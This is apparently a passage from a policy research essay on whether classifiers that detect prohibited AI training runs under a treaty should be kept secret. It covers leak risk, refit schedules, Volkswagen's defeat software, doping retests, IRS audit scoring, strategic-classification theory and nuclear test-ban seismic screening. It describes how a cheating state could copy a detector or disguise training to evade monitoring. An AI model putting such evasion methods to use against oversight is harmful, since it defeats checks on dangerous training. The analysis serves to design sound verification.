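A cheater can learn a lot about a classifier without stealing it. Since the 2010s, researchers have studied model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it inputs and recording the outputs. They have also found that inputs designed to fool one model often fool another that does the same job, which they call transfer. Most of that work is on image and text classifiers, where an attacker can send thousands of inputs. A cheater under a treaty would see far fewer outputs, but it could collect and label its own examples, because it knows which of its machines are training.

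Kimpson showed that a classifier is easy to rebuild from a published description. He followed Gargiulo and Kulp's design, recording 300 traces on his own chip and fitting the same kind of random forest. Tested on groups of workloads left out of its training data, it scored 0.933 out of 1 on a measure that averages performance across the classes. If each trace lasted five seconds, as in the original study, the recording took 25 minutes in total.

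Kimpson knew the features, which a cheater facing a secret classifier wouldn't, and he did not set out to test whether the copy and the original have the same blind spots. Still, a secret feature list might not be hard to guess. Kimpson adapted his 25 features from Gargiulo and Kulp's. Rahman and Tajdari tried four standard types of classifier, and the two best were close in performance. An inspecting side that hired from the same small field would probably choose something similar.

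How much a cheater can learn from the detector's verdicts depends on how often inspectors check. Suppose a state thinks a disguise has a 50% chance of working, and that if it doesn't work, the detector will raise an alarm 90% of the time. If the state tries the disguise on a machine that inspectors monitor constantly and hears nothing from them, it can be about 91% confident that the disguise works. If inspectors check that machine only one time in ten, and the state can't tell when, the same silence raises its confidence to just 52%. Random checks therefore make it harder for the state to learn about the classifier.

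Details of how the classifier works can also leak through people. The engineers who fit it and the officials who approve it know how it works, and negotiators may have to describe it to the other side to get it accepted. Kerckhoffs had the same worry about equipment held by too many people. To take an invented figure, if each person who knows has a 0.5% chance a year of revealing the details, by accident or on purpose, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% a year with 20 people and 39% with 100.

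The inspecting side might never learn of a leak. Dave Aitel, who ran a computer security company, objected to Swire's comparison between physical and computer security, suggesting that you would know if somebody stole your chair but may not know if somebody hacked your computer (Aitel, 2004). A stolen classifier is still on its owner's disk and keeps raising alarms on ordinary work, so its false alarm rate would look normal while the thief's disguised training went undetected.

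The inspecting side may also have to disclose its secret criteria to support an accusation. The accused state will ask how the inspectors know, and other governments will want an answer before they take sides. The inspectors can explain the classifier, or they can keep it secret and have a weaker case. False alarms create the same pressure, since an innocent state has good reason to demand an explanation.

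### How long the secret lasts

Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries thought that an army cipher needed to hold for only three or four hours, because orders go out of date quickly. He replied that some messages stay sensitive for longer, and that once the enemy breaks one message, it can read everything else sent with the same key. A classifier has to hold for much longer than a few hours, since a large training run can take months.

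If the chance of a leak is 10% a year, as with the 20 people above, the chance that the criteria stay secret is 90% for one year, 59% for five years (0.9^5) and 35% for ten. If two governments each keep a private classifier, the chance that both are still secret after five years is also 35%.

The inspecting side might not notice a leak, so it would have to replace the classifier on a schedule. The table below optimistically assumes that each replacement makes the stolen version useless. The last column uses the invented detection rates from the previous section, 75% for a classifier the cheater hasn't seen and 30% for one it has.

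| Time between refits | Chance of a leak before the next refit | Share of time the current version is exposed | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3% | 1% | 74% |
| 1 year | 10% | 5% | 73% |
| 2 years | 19% | 10% | 71% |
| 5 years | 41% | 22% | 65% |
| 10 years | 65% | 38% | 58% |

(For T years between refits, the share of time exposed is 1 − (1 − 0.9^T)/(0.105T). The 0.105 is the constant leak rate that adds up to 10% over a year.)

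These averages show little benefit from refitting more than once a year, but they assume that the cheater trains at random times. A cheater that had just stolen the classifier would start right away, so the inspecting side needs to retire the stolen version before the training is finished.

Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises would stretch a 100-day job to between 139 and 326 days. If the inspecting side refits its classifier every three months, even the shortest of these runs spans at least one refit, and the longest spans at least three. If it refits every five years, a run that starts at a random time has only an 8% to 18% chance of spanning a refit. The interval between refits should therefore be shorter than the shortest disguised run that would break the treaty, which probably means refitting every few months.

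That schedule might be hard to keep, because someone has to measure the false alarm rate of each new version and the inspected state may insist on vetting it. Kerckhoffs thought a cipher must allow its users to change keys at will, but he called this a deceptive advantage and warned against relying on it through a long campaign. Software companies have had similar trouble. Anderson cites a study that found IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them.

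The calculation also treats each leak as a separate accident. If the source is a spy on the inspecting side's staff, the cheater will get the new version too, and refitting will achieve little. The 59% covers only the file itself. A cheater can start work on a stand-in for the classifier the day the treaty is signed, so even a classifier that never leaks may protect less each year.

A daily random draw does much better on the same assumptions. If there is a 10% chance each year that one day's list leaks, the cheater would know the list about 0.03% of the time, compared with 5% for a classifier refitted every year. A spy who could read every list in advance would also defeat the draw, but only if the cheater had time to move its training off the chosen machines. Inspectors can shorten that time by drawing the list just before they measure.

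## What happened when regulators published or hid their compliance tests

Carmakers, athletes and taxpayers all have reasons to cheat. The bodies that check them all published the standard, meaning the rule that the tested party has to meet, but they have tried both publishing and hiding the test of whether someone meets it.

| Case | Public standard | What the tested party knew about the test | What it did not know |
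|---|---|---|---|
| US car emissions, before September 2015 | Emission limits | The exact laboratory procedure | Very little that mattered |
| US car emissions, afterwards | The same limits | Extra tests could use any normal driving conditions | What the extra tests were |
| The drug CERA, 2008 | A ban on the drug | Riders had to give urine and blood | That laboratories could detect it |
| Stored Olympic samples | The list of banned drugs | Retests could come years later | Which samples, when and by what method |
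| US income tax | Tax law | A computer scores returns for audit | The scoring formula |

A secret standard would be hard to defend because an honest party could break it without knowing, a problem that a secret test avoids, at least in principle. But if a treaty banned large training runs and counted every classifier alarm as a violation, the classifier's threshold would become the real standard, and a state whose permitted work resembled training couldn't tell whether it was complying. If an alarm only led to further investigation, the treaty text would remain the standard.

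### Volkswagen and the published driving cycle

US regulators test a new car in a laboratory, where it runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised this test. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and the engine's running time, which closely tracked the official procedure.

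Volkswagen's software turned a car's emission controls fully on during a test. In normal driving it weakened them, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen's US chief confirmed to the U.S. Congress that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. About 590,000 of them were in the United States, where the company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

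The EPA and other regulators investigated Volkswagen because outside researchers, at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation, had measured high emissions from its diesels on the road in 2014 (DieselNet, *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*). Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, about 16 months after the researchers published.

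Volkswagen's cheating software had to detect when a test was happening. It made little difference that the emission limit was public, and researchers exposed the fraud without a secret criterion by measuring the cars in conditions the software didn't recognize as a test. The closest equivalent under an AI treaty is a data centre that stops training whenever inspectors turn on a meter. Inspectors could prevent this by keeping their schedule secret or leaving the meter on. If the meter is always on, a cheater has to make training look like something else, and we can learn much less from Volkswagen's fraud about whether a secret classifier would help with that.

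The EPA responded by adding tests and refusing to describe them. In a letter to carmakers, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, Bunker (2015) warned them to expect testing beyond the standard cycles, under any conditions a car might reasonably meet in normal use. A public regulation already gave the EPA this power, so carmakers knew the range of possible tests but not which ones the EPA would run. The head of the agency's transportation office told reporters, "They don't need to know," according to Cook (2015) in *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*.

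The expanded testing soon produced another case. In January 2017 the EPA announced that it had found at least eight undisclosed pieces of software in Fiat Chrysler diesels that could alter their emissions, in a statement reprinted by Fleet Maintenance. The case covered about 104,000 vehicles from model years 2014 to 2016, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Fiat-Chrysler notified of violations of federal and California air quality regulations*. Fiat Chrysler had probably designed nearly all of these vehicles before the EPA announced the new tests, so the case is evidence that the tests could detect undisclosed software, but not that they deterred anyone from installing it.

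The EPA Office of Inspector General, in *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), concluded that the agency's improved controls gave reasonable assurance of detecting fraud. It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from secrecy, because the EPA also started testing more and under more realistic conditions. Those changes would probably have exposed Fiat Chrysler's software even if the agency had published every test.

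Europe relied less on secrecy. Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have had to pass a test on public roads, with portable instruments attached, as well as one in the laboratory. The rules for the road test are public, including the permitted ranges of speed, temperature and altitude. But traffic and weather make every drive different, so software can't recognize the test just by looking for a fixed sequence of speeds. Road measurements are less precise, however, so from 2020 the rules allowed new models to emit up to 1.43 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, to allow for instrument error.

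### A drug test that riders didn't expect

CERA is a long-lasting form of erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells. The drug company Roche developed it to treat anaemia, and the European Union approved it in July 2007. Some cyclists apparently thought they could use it without being caught because the molecule is large and little of it passes into urine.

Nobody had announced a test for the drug CERA when the Italian rider Riccardo Riccò tested positive during the 2008 Tour de France, according to VeloNews' *Riccardo Riccò tests positive; Saunier Duval team withdraws from Tour de France*. Riders didn't know that Roche had given samples of the drug and testing chemicals to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), as the company confirmed to BikeRadar for *Tour update*. The French anti-doping agency had checked every rider's blood before the race and then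 targeted those with suspicious values, as Cyclingnews explained in *Piepoli and Schumacher Tour de France samples positive for CERA*.

The secret test was not very good at first. According to German Sport University Cologne's *CERA (Mircera®)*, laboratories found CERA in one rider's urine and confirmed three more cases only months later, with a better test on blood. Secrecy hid the first test's weakness as well as its existence, and riders who knew of the weakness might have kept using the drug.

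But a secret test can't deter anyone who thinks it doesn't exist. Stokes (2008), in *CERA's shadow casts doubt*, objected to officials' claims that they were ahead of the cheats, because CERA had been on sale for almost a year before anyone tested positive. Laboratories had not tested any samples from before the summer of 2008 for the drug, and WADA's rules required them to keep urine for only three months. If officials had announced in 2007 that a test was coming, they might have caught fewer riders but prevented more doping. An AI treaty is meant to prevent dangerous training runs, so it would probably gain more from announcing a detector than from keeping it secret, provided the detector was good enough to support the announcement.

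Riccò's positive test revealed the secret test in July 2008, shortly before the Beijing Olympics. Even so, when the International Olympic Committee (IOC) retested 948 Beijing samples for CERA in early 2009, six athletes tested positive, as Stabroek News reported in *IOC finds seven more positive tests from Beijing* (2009). The IOC sanctioned five of them that November, including a gold medallist and a silver medallist. The athletes may not have heard or believed the news, or may have taken the drug beforehand. In Swire's comparison, the secret test was more like a covered pit than a hidden camera, because catching one person exposed it, but it still caught some athletes afterwards.

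### Tests that don't exist yet

The IOC could retest the Beijing samples because it has stored samples from every Games since 2004. An athlete who dopes at the Olympics can therefore be caught by methods invented up to eight years later, or ten under the current rules. Athletes know about the storage, and the IOC's president said the committee hoped this would make them think twice (IOC, 2008). But the committee doesn't disclose which sports and countries it plans to retest, because it thinks disclosing this would help cheaters.

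The IOC's *Anti-doping rule violations during or after the Games* (2020) and later figures from the International Testing Agency, which took over the retesting in 2018, show how many violations the retests added.

| Summer Games | Violations found during the Games | Found by retesting |
|---|---|---|
| Athens 2004 | 17 | 5 |
| Beijing 2008 | 7 | 65 |
| London 2012 | 9 | 73 |
| Rio 2016 | 8 | 10 positive tests by January 2026 |

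Laboratories retested 2,727 samples from the London Games, and about 2.7% led to a violation. Most of these cases came from a test for long-lasting traces of steroids that was not available in 2012, according to the International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022). The athletes had presumably stopped taking the drugs early enough to pass the tests they knew about, but they couldn't have practised against a test that hadn't been invented.

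It's less clear that storing samples deters doping. Kolliari-Turner, Lima and colleagues note in *Analysis of Anti-Doping Rule Violations that have impacted medal results* that athletes had known about possible retests since 2004, and that retests caught two Beijing medallists within months. Yet later retests caught at least 28 medallists from London. Some critics conclude that storage does little to deter doping. That may be too strong, since nobody knows how many athletes would have doped without it.

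Deterrence is only one possible explanation for the drop to ten positive tests for Rio. The Rio laboratory already had the steroid test that had caught so many London athletes, as the International Testing Agency (2023) points out, so fewer cases were left to find later. The IOC had also retested Beijing and London samples before Rio, partly to keep past cheats from competing there.

An inspecting side could similarly store recordings of power draw or chip telemetry and retest them later. A cheater would then have to disguise training from future classifiers as well as the current one, and spies couldn't steal the future ones because they wouldn't exist yet. Recordings are also easier to reuse than urine samples because a laboratory can make as many copies as it needs.

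Storage needs depend on the sensor. At four bytes per reading, nine counters read once a second (as in Rahman and Tajdari's study) produce about 1.1 gigabytes per chip per year, or 114 terabytes for 100,000 chips. Kimpson's current probe, at two bytes per reading, would produce about 12.6 terabytes a year for a single chip. Inspectors using a probe like that would probably have to store only a random selection of recordings. The inspected state may object to any archive, since better methods could extract more of its secrets from old recordings.

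Delay is a larger problem. In Kolliari-Turner and colleagues' data, retests that affected medals took an average of 6.8 years after the Games to produce an announced violation. In September 2026, arbitrators disqualified a wrestler because of a sample he gave in August 2016, as the International Testing Agency reported in *The ITA acknowledges CAS ADD decision disqualifying results of wrestler Soslan Daurov*. Sports officials can still take back a medal after seven years, but a state that secretly trained a model would have been using it throughout that time and might have used it to build several better ones. Stored recordings would therefore be most useful if inspectors reanalysed them every few months.

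### The formula that picks tax returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps secret a formula that looks even more like a classifier. The formula scores tax returns by how likely an audit is to change the tax owed. Staff review high-scoring returns and choose some to audit. The IRS fits the formula to results from audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, much as an inspecting side would fit a classifier to labelled recordings.

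A tax cheat who had the IRS's formula for selecting returns to audit could adjust a false return until it passed, as a cheat could with a workload classifier. Congress changed section 6103 of the tax code in 1981, after two citizens had sued for data from the random audits. No law can now force the IRS to reveal its selection standards, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that this would seriously impair enforcement. Protecting the data matters because an outsider could use it to fit a similar formula.

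Nobody can measure the effect of this secrecy by comparing compliance before and after publication, because the IRS has never published the formula. Its estimates of misreporting suggest that withholding and third-party reporting matter more than secrecy. For 2014 to 2016, it estimated that people misreported about 1% of income, such as wages, on which someone else withholds tax and reports the amount to the IRS. For income with little or no such reporting, the figure was 55%. The formula is secret in both cases, but wage earners know that the IRS has another record of their income and that their employers have already withheld much of the tax. The comparison is imperfect, since people whose income isn't reported by someone else differ in other ways, but it suggests that a well-known check can work very well if the tested party can't alter the evidence.

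The secret formula also decides only whom to audit. An auditor then applies public tax law, and the taxpayer can challenge the result without knowing the score. Athletes can contest a positive test too. Davide Rebellin, the cyclist who lost his Beijing silver medal, took his case to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (*TAS 2009/A/2018 Davide Rebellin c. CIO*). A treaty could similarly use a secret classifier to choose sites for inspection, if inspectors could then find evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier. A secret classifier would be much harder to justify if its score were the only evidence.

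### A state can refuse the test

These regulators had more power to insist on a test than a treaty body has over states. Taxpayers can't opt out, and a carmaker that won't accept undisclosed tests has to give up the American market. Volkswagen admitted its cheating after US regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. Sports federations had only slightly more choice about the world anti-doping rules, because the IOC threatened to drop the sport of any federation that hadn't adopted them by the 2004 Games.

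A state can refuse to sign a treaty, demand to see the detector first, or withdraw later. Secrecy therefore risks losing the state's participation, a risk these regulators mostly avoid. Suppose a secret classifier would catch 75% of prohibited training and a published one 65%. If the state would certainly accept the published classifier, the secret one catches more on average only if the chance that the state refuses it is below about 13% (1 − 65/75). These rates are invented to illustrate how a small risk of refusal can cancel a fairly large gain in detection.

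In one of the doping cases, investigators concluded that cheating in Russia was centralised and that the country had systematically manipulated its doping controls. The IOC ordered retests of all the Russian samples from London, and Russian athletes account for 21 of the 73 London violations. Retesting could work because the IOC had collected the samples in London and kept them outside Russia. If Russia had held them, even a secret test might have found nothing. Recordings of a state's computers would need similar protection, but they would be made inside that state's own buildings, and the state would have to agree to let them leave.

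## When a hidden rule produces more errors than a published one

Keeping a classifier's criteria secret hides them from honest operators as well as cheaters. If an operator's permitted work looks like training, the operator can't tell what to change to avoid an alarm. Researchers have studied this problem mostly with banks and universities in mind, and some have concluded that a decision-maker can make fewer errors by publishing its rule.

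Strategic classification is the study of rules for sorting people who can change what the rule measures. For example, if a bank favours applicants with several credit cards, some people will open more cards, which doesn't make them more likely to repay a loan. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) described this as a game in which the decision-maker first publishes a rule and the people it applies to then respond. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) notes that people seldom know the whole rule in practice, and that researchers have not agreed on a standard way to model partial knowledge.

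### What each side tries to achieve

Each person, or agent, has features x and a true label h(x), which is +1 if they deserve to pass and −1 if they don't. The decision-maker chooses a classifier f, which also gives +1 or −1. An agent can change its features from x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and it picks the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′).

Passing instead of failing is worth 2 to the agent (from −1 to +1), so it will spend up to 2 on changes. If Δ_f(x) stands for the features it ends up with, the decision-maker wants the f that minimises the share of wrong verdicts after everyone has responded:

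err(f, f) = P[h(x) ≠ f(Δ_f(x))].

When people can raise their scores in order to pass, the usual solution is to raise the threshold. Suppose people with a score of at least 0 deserve to pass, each added point takes one unit of effort, and anyone will put in up to two units to pass. The decision-maker then sets the threshold at 2. Deserving people can reach it with two units of effort or less, while everyone else would need more than two. This produces no errors, but only if deserving people know the threshold.

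### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens when a decision-maker builds a rule of this kind and then hides it. The agents look at past verdicts, form an estimate f̂ of the rule, and respond to the estimate. The price of opacity is the error rate under the hidden rule minus the error rate under the published one:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

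The first term is the share of wrong verdicts when the decision-maker uses f and the agents respond to f̂. If the price is positive, secrecy causes more errors than it prevents.

Secrecy changes the verdict for only some agents. Ghalme and colleagues proved that these agents would all pass under the published rule and fail under the hidden one. Each of these failures adds an error if the agent deserves to pass and removes one if the agent doesn't. The change in the error rate is therefore the share of agents who deserve to pass but fail because of secrecy, minus the share who don't deserve to pass and fail because of secrecy.

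This leads to a simple test. The price must be positive if

P(E) > 2 err(f\*, f\*) + 2ε₁,

where E is the set of agents whose verdict secrecy changes, f\* is the best possible published rule, and ε₁ is how much worse the decision-maker's own rule does. The right-hand side is just twice the error rate of the published rule. Suppose that rate is 5% and secrecy changes 12% of verdicts. Every undeserving agent that secrecy stops was an error under the published rule, so there can be at most 5% of them. At least 7% must then be deserving agents who now fail, and the price is at least 2 percentage points.

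A tiny mistake in the agents' estimate of the threshold can have a large effect, because agents move only as far as they think they must. If the threshold is 2 and they believe it is 1.99, every agent who relies on that estimate fails. When scores follow a standard normal distribution, about 48% of agents score between 0 and 2 and so need to move.

Ghalme and colleagues simulated agents who each learned a hidden rule from between 4 and 4,096 past verdicts. Compared with publishing the rule, hiding it raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points with the smallest samples. The increase levelled off at about 30 points once agents had seen 100 verdicts, even though their estimates of the rule were by then nearly perfect. With 20,222 real loan requests from the lending site Prosper and simulated responses, the increase fell from about 9 points to about 4 as agents saw more verdicts.

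Part of the remaining increase in errors under secrecy comes from assuming that agents aim exactly at the estimated threshold. In another simulation, agents aimed past it by a safety margin. This could eliminate the increase on the loan data, but it took about 1,000 past verdicts and a margin that used 10% of the agent's budget. Secrecy can also reduce errors, and Ghalme and colleagues found a population for which it kept doing so however much the agents learned.

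A more serious objection is that the comparison uses the same rule whether it is hidden or published. A decision-maker who expected nobody to move would set the threshold at 0, not 2, and if nobody did move, it would make no errors. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden rule with no allowance for gaming can sometimes make fewer errors than the best published one. The extra errors they attribute to secrecy come from hiding a rule designed to be public. But a decision-maker who hides the rule has trouble predicting how people will respond, so it may not know which rule to use instead.

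### An honest operator near the threshold

The same thing can happen to a data centre. Suppose a detector scores workloads from 0 to 100 by how much they resemble training and raises an alarm above 60. An honest operator runs inference that scores 62. It can lower the score by changing how it schedules the work, but each point costs $10,000 in lost speed. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

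If the threshold is public, the operator spends $20,000 to lower its score to 60 and passes. Suppose instead that the threshold is secret and the operator thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80. The operator then sees a 55% risk of an alarm if it leaves the work unchanged, and only a score of 40 seems completely safe.

The operator's choice depends on how much an alarm would cost it. If an investigation would cost $300,000, each point of reduction saves an expected $7,500 but costs $10,000, so the operator changes nothing and sets off the alarm. If an investigation would cost $1 million, each point saves an expected $25,000, so the operator goes down to 40 and spends $220,000, of which $200,000 was unnecessary.

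| Who runs the work | Threshold published | Threshold secret |
|---|---|---|
| Honest operator, alarm costs $300,000 | Spends $20,000 and passes | Spends nothing, sets off the alarm |
| Honest operator, alarm costs $1 million | Spends $20,000 and passes | Spends $220,000 and passes |
| Cheater starting at 75, alarm costs $50 million | Spends $150,000 and passes | Spends $350,000 and passes |

In this example, secrecy makes cheating harder, but the only operator it flags is an honest one. Secrecy would help more if training were hard to disguise. If the cheater couldn't get its score below 50, it would certainly pass under the published threshold but face a 25% risk of an alarm under the secret one, which might deter it.

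*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) proves that agents respond in this all-or-nothing way whenever they think every threshold in a range is equally likely. If crossing the whole range would take more effort than a pass is worth to them, nobody moves. If it would take less, everyone for whom reaching the safe end is worth the effort moves there.

The price of opacity counts only wrong verdicts, so it misses the $200,000 that the second operator wasted. Two other measures count spending. Social burden is the least that a deserving agent would have to spend to pass, whether or not it actually spends that much. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) extends this to hidden rules by requiring a guaranteed pass. The burden for both honest operators is then $20,000 under the published threshold and $220,000 under the secret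 one. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) instead counts what deserving agents actually spend. That measure assigns no costs to the operator that gives up, so it needs to be read alongside the false alarm rate.

An honest operator can also get itself wrongly flagged by guessing at a hidden rule. One simulated applicant on the lending site Prosper would have got a loan with her true details. But the site had turned down nearly everyone she could learn from, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and was refused. An operator might similarly reschedule its inference in a way that looks more like training.

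### Rules that change while people adapt

An inspecting side that keeps its classifier secret would probably have to replace it every few months in case it leaks. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a similar situation, in which agents arrive one at a time and the decision-maker can change the rule after each one. Each agent sees every past rule but not the current one.

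The agents respond to a weighted average of the past rules. The latest has weight 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is close to 0, agents consider only the latest rule. If it is close to 1, they give old rules almost as much weight as new ones.

Shao and colleagues compared the guaranteed limit on a decision-maker's mistakes under hidden and published rules. They found that hiding the rule can multiply this limit by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 10 when γ is 0.9. The extra mistakes come from agents who are still adapting to old rules. Even if the decision-maker finds a perfect rule, deserving agents may fail because they keep making changes that suited earlier rules. With γ at 0.9 and a long history, a new rule takes seven rounds to make up more than half of the average.

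Another factor that can multiply the bound is k_in, the largest number of different starting points from which agents can end up looking the same. Under a published rule, an agent who can't pass has no reason to change anything, so the decision-maker sees its true features and can learn from the mistake. Under a hidden rule, the agent may make a change that doesn't help. If five kinds of agent could have ended up with those features, the decision-maker can't tell which kind it has failed. The same factor also appears under published rules if agents who can't pass change their features anyway.

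These factors apply to a worst-case guarantee, so they don't mean that hiding a classifier would lead to ten times as many errors in practice. Shao and colleagues let an adversary choose the order of agents, consider only decision-makers who don't randomise, and assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly. They proved that each factor is unavoidable in some settings, but not that both can apply in full at once. If there are only a few candidate rules, a cautious decision-maker can keep its mistakes to roughly that number.

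Agents who experiment can cause more mistakes than the factors suggest. Shao and colleagues give an example with just two candidate rules, in which agents use common learning methods that sometimes try the second-best option. The number of mistakes then grows without limit as more agents arrive.

### Revealing part of the rule

A decision-maker can also reveal partial information about its rule. In the model used by Cohen and colleagues, agents start with shared beliefs about which rule is in use. The decision-maker publishes a list of possible rules, which must include the real one. Agents discard any rule not on the list, update their beliefs about the rest, and choose the change that maximizes their chance of passing minus the cost of making it.

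One of their examples shows how a partial list can work better than either full secrecy or full publication. An unqualified agent has a score of 0 and a qualified one has a score of 0.4. An agent gains 1 from passing and loses 1 for each unit it raises its score. The real threshold is 0.5, but the agents assign a 20% chance to 0.1, 10% to 0.5 and 70% to 0.7.

| What the decision-maker reveals | Unqualified agent (0) | Qualified agent (0.4) |
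|---|---|---|
| The threshold is 0.5 | Moves to 0.5 and passes | Moves to 0.5 and passes |
| Nothing | Moves to 0.7 and passes | Moves to 0.7 and passes |
| The threshold is 0.1 or 0.5 | Moves to 0.1 and fails | Moves to 0.5 and passes |

After seeing the partial list, both agents think there is a two-thirds chance that the threshold is 0.1. The unqualified agent can get a two-thirds chance of meeting the threshold at a cost of 0.1, but adding the remaining third to be certain would cost another 0.4. The partial list works because the qualified agent already scores above 0.1, so certainty costs it only 0.1.

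Choosing the list requires knowing what the agents believe. Cohen and colleagues proved that even with this knowledge, finding the best list is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always works. They found efficient methods for agents who consider all possible thresholds equally likely.

Hikri and Rosenfeld drop the probabilities and assume that agents make a change only if it would satisfy every rule on the list. Hiding only the threshold then has the same effect as making changes harder. It can discourage gaming, but it can't raise accuracy above what the best rule would achieve if nobody gamed it. Hiding which of several different rules applies can raise accuracy above that limit. In one artificial dataset, accuracy was 88.4% with a single published rule, 94.5% when agents faced two possible rules and 99.2% when they faced three.

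Hikri and Rosenfeld found that, on US employment data, rules designed for partial secrecy stopped gaining accuracy once a moderate amount of secrecy was allowed. When they hid the exact weights of a rule designed for full publication, its accuracy soon fell to 50%, no better than guessing. This supports the objection that Ghalme and colleagues measured the harm from hiding the wrong rule.

### From loan applicants to treaty members

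Treaty members differ from loan applicants in ways that affect these results. For example, there may be only two members. But each would run many workloads, so the inspecting side could still calculate the price of opacity by counting workloads instead of people.

Hiding the rule would probably add far fewer errors than it did in the simulation with normally distributed scores, where nearly half the population had to adapt to pass. Podimata notes that most of this research assumes deserving agents adapt too. Most honest operators wouldn't need to, because their work already passes. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flagged only about 3% of undisguised permitted work. That share would rise if the inspecting side lowered the threshold to catch disguised training.

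A positive price also wouldn't settle whether to publish. Take 10,000 workloads, of which 100 are prohibited. Suppose a secret classifier flags 3% of the permitted work and catches 75 of the prohibited workloads, for a total of 322 errors. If the inspecting side publishes it, two-thirds of the honest operators that it would have flagged adjust their work, which leaves 99 false alarms. But cheaters adjust too, and the classifier catches only 30 of them, for a total of 169 errors. (The 75% and 30% are the same invented rates as before.)

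Publishing the rule produces fewer total errors, with a price of opacity of about 1.5 percentage points. It avoids 198 false alarms but lets 45 more prohibited workloads through, so secrecy is better if missing one of those workloads is more than 4.4 times as bad as a false alarm. If cheating were ten times rarer, the break-even ratio would be about 44. Treaty members might well consider missing a large secret training run more than 44 times as bad as a false alarm, especially if a false alarm leads only to a few questions. So Ghalme and colleagues' recommendation to publish a rule when the price of opacity is positive doesn't carry over to a treaty.

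The standard remedy of raising the threshold doesn't carry over to treaties either, because it relies on everyone having a similar, limited budget. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) models agents who value the verdict differently, which is closer to a treaty. A government that wants a secret model may be willing to spend thousands of times more than an honest operator would spend to avoid an alarm. A threshold too expensive for that government would be too expensive for everyone else. Inspectors therefore need to measure something that is physically hard to disguise, not just expensive to disguise.

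One result does hold against a cheater with unlimited money. Cohen and colleagues proved that publishing the rule minimises false alarms, the share of deserving agents who fail. They also proved that revealing nothing never lets through more undeserving agents than publishing does, and it can let through fewer. Their argument applies to each agent separately, so it doesn't depend on a large population or equal budgets. Any agent who would pass a hidden threshold would also find it worthwhile to pass the same threshold if it were public. The proof covers only a single score with costs that depend on distance, and it doesn't account for improvements that outside testers might make to a published classifier.

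The harm to honest operators would also be uneven. In the Prosper simulation, secrecy most harmed users who had few connections to learn from. A major power could build a stand-in for the detector and check its permitted work in advance, but a small data centre probably couldn't, so small operators might get the most false alarms even though they have the least to hide.

The multipliers that Shao and colleagues found are a poor guide to how many errors a treaty detector would make, but the same cause of error would be present. Honest operators who had adjusted to one version of a classifier could start setting off alarms when a new version replaced it. The inspecting side could reduce these false alarms by keeping recordings of permitted work that passed the old version and testing the new one on them before using it.

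The form of partial disclosure that Cohen and colleagues propose is harder to transfer to a treaty. Their agents accept the published list and update their beliefs. A government under inspection would also ask why its rival had chosen that list, and might work out that the lowest threshold was a decoy. It may also have spies, in which case the inspecting side can't be sure what that government believes.

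A safer form of partial disclosure would be to publish a condition that honest operators can easily meet and a training run can't, and to keep the rest of the classifier secret. The condition could be a cap on the data that flows in and out of each group of chips. Scher and Thiergart's traffic figures suggest that there is a wide range in which to set the cap. Even if newer methods cut training traffic ten-thousandfold, it would still be about 150 times the inference traffic. An operator that stayed under the cap would know that it wouldn't trigger an alarm, without learning anything about the secret classifier. A training run that fitted inside one group wouldn't trigger an alarm either, so the groups would have to be small.

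## The published seismic criteria of the nuclear test ban

The nuclear test ban combines published detection criteria with private ones. Countries adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in 1996 to ban all nuclear explosions. It isn't yet in force because some of the countries that must ratify it haven't, but its monitoring system is already running. Seismic stations around the world send recordings to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which analyses them for the member states.

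Nearly everything the stations pick up is harmless. *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis* (Anderson and Selby, 2012) reports 12,120 events in the data centre's records for 2008, a year in which no country is known to have tested a nuclear weapon. The data centre therefore uses event screening to mark events consistent with natural or non-nuclear causes, so that governments can concentrate on the rest. *Multiple discriminant screening procedure for test ban verification*, a 1973 article in *Nature*, argued that planning for evasion was futile until monitors could identify all natural earthquakes of a similar size.

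### Two ways to measure one event

A discriminant is a quantity that separates explosions from earthquakes. One of the oldest compares two measures of an event's size. Body-wave magnitude, mb, comes from the first waves to arrive, which travel through the Earth's interior and shake the ground about once a second. Surface-wave magnitude, Ms, comes from slower waves that travel along the surface and take about 20 seconds per cycle. Both magnitudes are logarithms of the wave's size, corrected for distance and other effects, so one extra unit means a wave ten times as large.

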